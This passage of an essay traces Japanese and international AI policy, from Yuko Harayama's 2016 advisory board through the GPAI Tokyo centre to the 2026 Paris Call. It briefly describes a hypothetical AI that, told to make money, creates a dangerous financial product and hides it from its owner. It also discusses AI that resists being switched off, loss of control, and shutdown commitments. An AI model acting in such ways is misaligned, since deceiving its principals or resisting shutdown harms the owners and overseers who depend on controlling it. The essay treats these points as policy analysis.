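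This was the Board's text, not Harayama's personal forecast, and it was based on opinions that officials had collected from experts. Neither her 2016 slides nor the minutes of the last two meetings contain a forecast of her own. In the slides, "not science fiction!" describes what the Board had chosen to study.

The first premise is reassuring only if a system with a harmless objective is itself harmless. One member argued roughly this: AI efficiently achieves whatever goal people give it, so if they choose the goal well, it should not run out of control. Another comment in the same collection gives a good counterexample, in which the harm comes from how an AI pursues the goal its owner set. Told to make money, the AI invents a financial product as dangerous as subprime loans and hides it so cleverly that even its owner fails to notice.

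This distinction now comes up every day with AI agents. A person gives an agent a task, and the agent chooses the intermediate steps, often many of them, without anyone approving each one. The premise is still roughly true, because the overall task usually comes from a human, but it is much less reassuring than it seemed in 2017. Hashimoto's worry about systems that act and learn by themselves has held up better.

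The second premise looks weaker too. On the education page, the Board listed abilities that machine learning seemed unable to acquire, including a deep understanding of meaning, communication, and identifying problems worth solving. It advised schools to concentrate on these. Less than six years later, ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public, using an extension of the same deep learning that Matsuo had described to the Board as the field's central advance. The Board's confidence depended on a view of what existing methods could do, and those methods soon went well beyond it. This doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive, and most of the "coming decades" are still ahead.

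The request to connect realistic and worst-case discussion was sound, but the Board never tried to do so. Its own table would have been a good place to start. The Board could have added a system that resists being switched off, and asked the same questions about responsibility, insurance and research as it did for the car. Instead, the report included controllability among researchers' duties in a heading, but treated loss of control as remote in a box ten pages earlier.

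### The 2025 engineering study

Harayama, Matsuo and Shimpo were later among the 22 members of a project on AI and risk at the Engineering Academy of Japan, an association of senior engineers. The project team interviewed researchers, companies and lawmakers in Japan and abroad. Its results, like the Board's, are attributed to the group, with none attributed to Harayama in particular.

The introduction to the full Japanese version, 日本工学アカデミー's *「5G/6G時代のAI利活用戦略」/「生成AIをはじめとしたAIによる社会変容とリスクマネジメントに関する調査研究」成果報告書* (2025), covers a broader range of dangers than the Board did. These include leaks, tampering and attacks on computer systems, the electricity that training consumes, and the possibility that people who rely on AI will think less well. It also covers war and economic security as background that any plan for AI has to consider.

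The academy's engineers usefully distinguished general-purpose AI from conscious AI, since a system can handle many kinds of task without being conscious. They then wrote that if AI did become conscious, it might choose actions that people had not intended. That condition is probably too narrow, because Hashimoto's autonomous system and the AI with the hidden loans didn't need consciousness to choose such actions, only a goal and enough freedom in pursuing it.

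The Engineering Academy of Japan had fewer doubts than the Board about making proposals. According to the English summary of its *Research on Social Implementation and Risk Management of Advanced AI* (2025), it recommended more transparent and reliable AI, more general AI, better interfaces, and laws and education to match. It thus treated more general AI as a goal and reliability as the main safeguard. Its advice on interfaces includes "Zero UI", which removes screens and buttons so that people hardly notice they are using a machine. This would be convenient for many of the old people in the Board's cases, but it would also make it harder for them to know when there was something to refuse.

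## International cooperation on AI and science

Harayama hoped the Board would have some influence abroad too. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of its fifth meeting, in October 2016, she told members that the United States, European countries and others were holding similar discussions and that their lists of issues were converging. She wanted countries to work through those issues on a common basis. She said the discussions abroad would also affect Japan, and asked the Board to think about how to make good use of that.

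The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa distinguished two reasons for looking abroad. Countries can share research and analysis, and a problem that starts in one country can spread to others through the global economy. Harayama said she had mainly meant the second reason. A carmaker, for instance, might design its software for the country with the loosest rules and then try to sell the same car everywhere.

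Similar lists are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Two governments can both put "responsibility" on a list while one blames the driver and the other the manufacturer. The people writing the lists also read each other's documents, as Harayama had, so some resemblance was to be expected. Translation can hide differences as well. When Shoko Suzuki, another member, asked for English wording that would have influence abroad, Harayama replied that pairing each Japanese concept with an English one was the hardest part of the job.

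### Whether Japan needs strong companies to be heard

Matsuo doubted that good ideas would be enough. For example, he said that because Japan had lost the search engine industry, it had become just another user and could no longer usefully debate what a search engine should be like. He wanted Japan to join the international debate on ethics and build up its AI industry at the same time.

Arai questioned whether a country had to win in order to take part, and thought that industrial competitiveness belonged in a different report. She pointed to Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a search engine to remove results about them. In her view, the Europeans had understood the technology well enough to see its weak points, since deletion is expensive for a search engine that works statistically, and their refusal was a way of taking part. She wanted Japan to find its own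 position too, rather than simply compete on American terms.

Harayama said she didn't see the two views as opposed. She argued that ordinary economic competition was a poor guide to information because information is partly a public good, meaning roughly that one person's use leaves no less for others. She said the Board's job was to point out what was new and needed watching. Whether anyone profited from it was a separate matter, though she would be glad if Japanese companies did.

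This settles what belonged in the report, but not the factual question of whether a country without strong AI companies can influence the rules, on which Matsuo and Arai disagreed. Arai's example only partly supports her. The European Union's highest court established the right to be forgotten in 2014, and Google had to comply to keep doing business there. Europe had no big search engine of its own, but it did have courts and several hundred million customers. Japan's market is smaller, and the Board had no power to give orders. Matsuo objected to the example because he thought Europe had merely reacted to technology made by others, whereas he wanted Japan to help decide how AI developed.

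Wakatabe raised a related difficulty. Governments normally deal with a dominant company through competition policy, but it is less clear what one government should do about a company that is dominant worldwide. Harayama admitted that the Board had said little about monopolies of information and promised to look again at the draft.

### Two Japanese routes to the OECD

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was already promoting AI principles abroad without Harayama's involvement. It ran its own expert group on networked AI from February to June 2016 and took principles for AI development to the G7 meeting in Takamatsu that April. It then pursued the subject at the OECD, whose members adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019. The Recommendation, which is not legally binding, calls for AI to be transparent and safe, to respect human rights and democratic values, and to have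 somebody accountable for it.

Harayama's Board, under the Cabinet Office, had little contact with this work. Its draft on the duties of researchers listed the ministry's eight principles in a footnote. At the end of the October meeting, Hashimoto asked who would represent Japan at an OECD forum on AI the following month. Harayama said she was negotiating to give a talk by video from Tokyo. Masaki Fukuda, a ministry official, explained that the ministry was paying for the forum and hosting it jointly with the OECD, and that Susumu Hirano of Chuo University would present its expert group's results. Harayama agreed that the ministry was in charge on the Japanese side and said her Board was asking to take part. On this evidence, she supported the OECD work from outside and did not write its principles.

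Harayama had worked at the OECD and had a clear idea of why it mattered. She told the Board that the organisation budgets in two-year cycles and that digitalisation, including a good deal of AI, would be a central theme of the cycle beginning in 2017. Governments cite OECD reports in their own documents, so if the Board could get its ideas into those reports, it might steer the international discussion instead of just watching it.

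Much of her other international work that autumn was science diplomacy, in which governments use scientific cooperation to improve their relations, or use diplomacy to help scientists work together. On 2 October she presented Society 5.0 and the Board in her keynote at a working lunch in Kyoto for science ministers from 23 countries. She, Matsuo and Nishikawa were also due to speak at a World Economic Forum event for young leaders. The UK–Japan meeting for which she made her 2016 slides was also part of this diplomacy. CSTI organised it with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, so the two countries could compare their successes and problems in AI policy.

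Harayama had good international contacts, especially in France. NICT records that she joined the board of the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain in 2007 and received the Legion of Honour in 2011. At RIKEN, international relations became a formal part of her job.

### The Hiroshima AI Process and the Tokyo centre

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used it to start the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October that year, the G7 leaders welcomed the resulting guiding principles and voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders also asked their ministers to cooperate on projects with GPAI and other organisations.

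GPAI's experts come from universities, companies, non-profit groups and public bodies. They carry out applied projects, and member governments meet to discuss an annual work plan. Support centres provide the staff and administration. The Tokyo centre is the third, after Paris and Montreal. The Japanese government proposed it because it wanted research on putting the Hiroshima documents into practice and evidence about generative AI that policymakers could use.

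The centre opened on 1 July 2024, according to its own account in the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*. Its host, NICT, is an institute under the communications ministry. Harayama, who was running the centre, had asked that ministry for a place in its OECD work eight years before the opening. NICT's CV for her lists no earlier GPAI post, though it is short and may omit unpaid expert work.

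That same month, GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI. A post on the OECD's AI website, *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), explains that the two had pursued similar aims separately, the OECD through policy work since 2016 and GPAI through projects since 2019. The combined partnership is based at the OECD, and all GPAI members take part on an equal footing. The merger had an obvious attraction for Harayama because it brought the experts who run projects together with the people who write OECD reports, and she had wanted the Board's ideas to go into those reports.

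### The centre's work under Harayama

The centre at first worked mainly on SAFE, a project on AI safety. Its staff presented SAFE at an OECD side event in Paris in October 2024 (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Participation in the OECD Global Strategic Group*, 2024). Harayama and the heads of the other two centres spoke there about what GPAI could still contribute now that it was part of the OECD's work.

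The largest event so far was a workshop in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 137 of them in person. Of the participants, 41% came from Asia, 26% from Europe, 13% from North America and 12% from Africa. Government agencies accounted for 44%, more than any other sector. This is a wider group than the G7 could offer, though government participants may be less willing than academics to criticise governments.

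The participants split into 12 groups and designed projects. One would create "living labs" where people in poorer countries could try out AI and share what worked. Another would form a consortium to collect data in neglected languages, starting with the UN's list of endangered ones, and develop ways to measure whether AI is culturally safe. A third would help developers of open-source AI find tools for using it responsibly.

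The proposal closest to Harayama's 2016 argument dealt with governance frameworks. A company may have to consider the OECD principles, an American risk management framework, international technical standards, European codes and the Hiroshima documents. Many comparisons of these exist, but the staff who apply them still find it hard to see where they overlap or conflict. The group wanted to break each framework down into the specific activities it sets out, match those activities across frameworks, and then run exercises to test whether the result was usable. In the survey afterwards, one participant wrote that the frameworks fit together badly in structure and in their "underlying principles". If that is right, the convergence Harayama saw in 2016 was fairly superficial.

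The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) gives examples of projects proposed for 2026, which include work on languages and cultures but not the comparison of frameworks.

Agentic AI has become another large part of the centre's work. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) records that in June 2025 the centre was preparing to lead a project on agentic AI with the OECD secretariat. That November, Harayama and a guest researcher, Merve Hickok, presented a plan to collect examples of how people use agents in practice. Other experts asked them to cover more countries and subjects. The interview findings that Harayama took to Paris in June 2026 came from this project. The project starts from real cases, whereas the Board started from mostly imagined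 ones.

The centre's student project also collects cases. In the year to March 2026, about 40 students interviewed more than 15 companies and other organisations in Japan about their use of AI. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *2025年度 学生コミュニティプロジェクト活動報告会 実施報告* (2026) reports that organisations treated AI as an aid and kept people responsible for decisions about structural safety and official procedures. One student reported that software cut translators' workload by up to about 70%, but that translators had to correct its output, which was hardest for complicated texts, and clients often did not pay enough for the extra effort. A list of principles would miss a problem like this, although the interviews cannot show how common any of these experiences are.

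Harayama said a Japanese team had led the project since 2021, counting an earlier version, and that the three centres now ran it together. Her final goal was to bring the students' findings into GPAI's international discussions. A student community had also started in India after a small workshop there in February 2026. Yuna Nishiyama, a University of Tokyo student who attended, noticed that the Indian students wanted to change AI systems, while the Japanese students mostly discussed how to use them. Matsuo had had a similar worry ten years earlier.

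In January 2026, Harayama gave a talk titled "AI for people and progress" at a forum in Hiroshima. She described GPAI as a community of experts that connects policy with practice, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026). She also spoke of closer cooperation with AI safety institutes around the world.

Most of these accounts come from the centre itself. They record who attended, what people proposed and which projects are under way, but they don't record any government changing a law or company changing a product as a result. The centre is only two years old, so it may be too early to expect such changes.

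### The Paris Call and voluntary cooperation

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI that produced a declaration called the Paris Call. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined online. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she mentioned cyberattacks and loss of control, and said that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders. Harayama had made the same argument in 2016, with less alarming examples.

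Sources disagree about whether Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Prime Minister Takaichi did not. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and omits Japan, but Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone.

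The Dutch list is probably the later one. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch text also includes a call for results in "verification", as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Canadian text lacks the word and looks like an earlier version. So Japan most likely signed slightly after the first six. However, the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list, which doesn't fit this order.

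Signing would have committed Japan to little anyway. Signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds nothing where there are no such standards. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate", but made a firmer commitment to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. This is roughly what Matsuo would have predicted, since the countries and companies with the most powerful AI have little to lose by staying away.

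Voluntary cooperation can still be useful without penalties if it produces information. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A government with no testing laboratory could then learn from other people's tests. Customers could compare two models on the same measure, and competitors could see if a company left out an awkward result. The OECD already does something similar for the Hiroshima code by publishing developers' answers to a common set of questions about how they manage risk.

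Such reporting is weak because companies describe themselves. A developer can answer every question and still leave out an important incident, and outsiders may never find out. Shared evidence is also most useful when some authority can act on it, as European courts could with search engines. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. If it does, it could propose independent checks on what developers report under the Hiroshima code, which would address part of CeSIA's complaint without a treaty.
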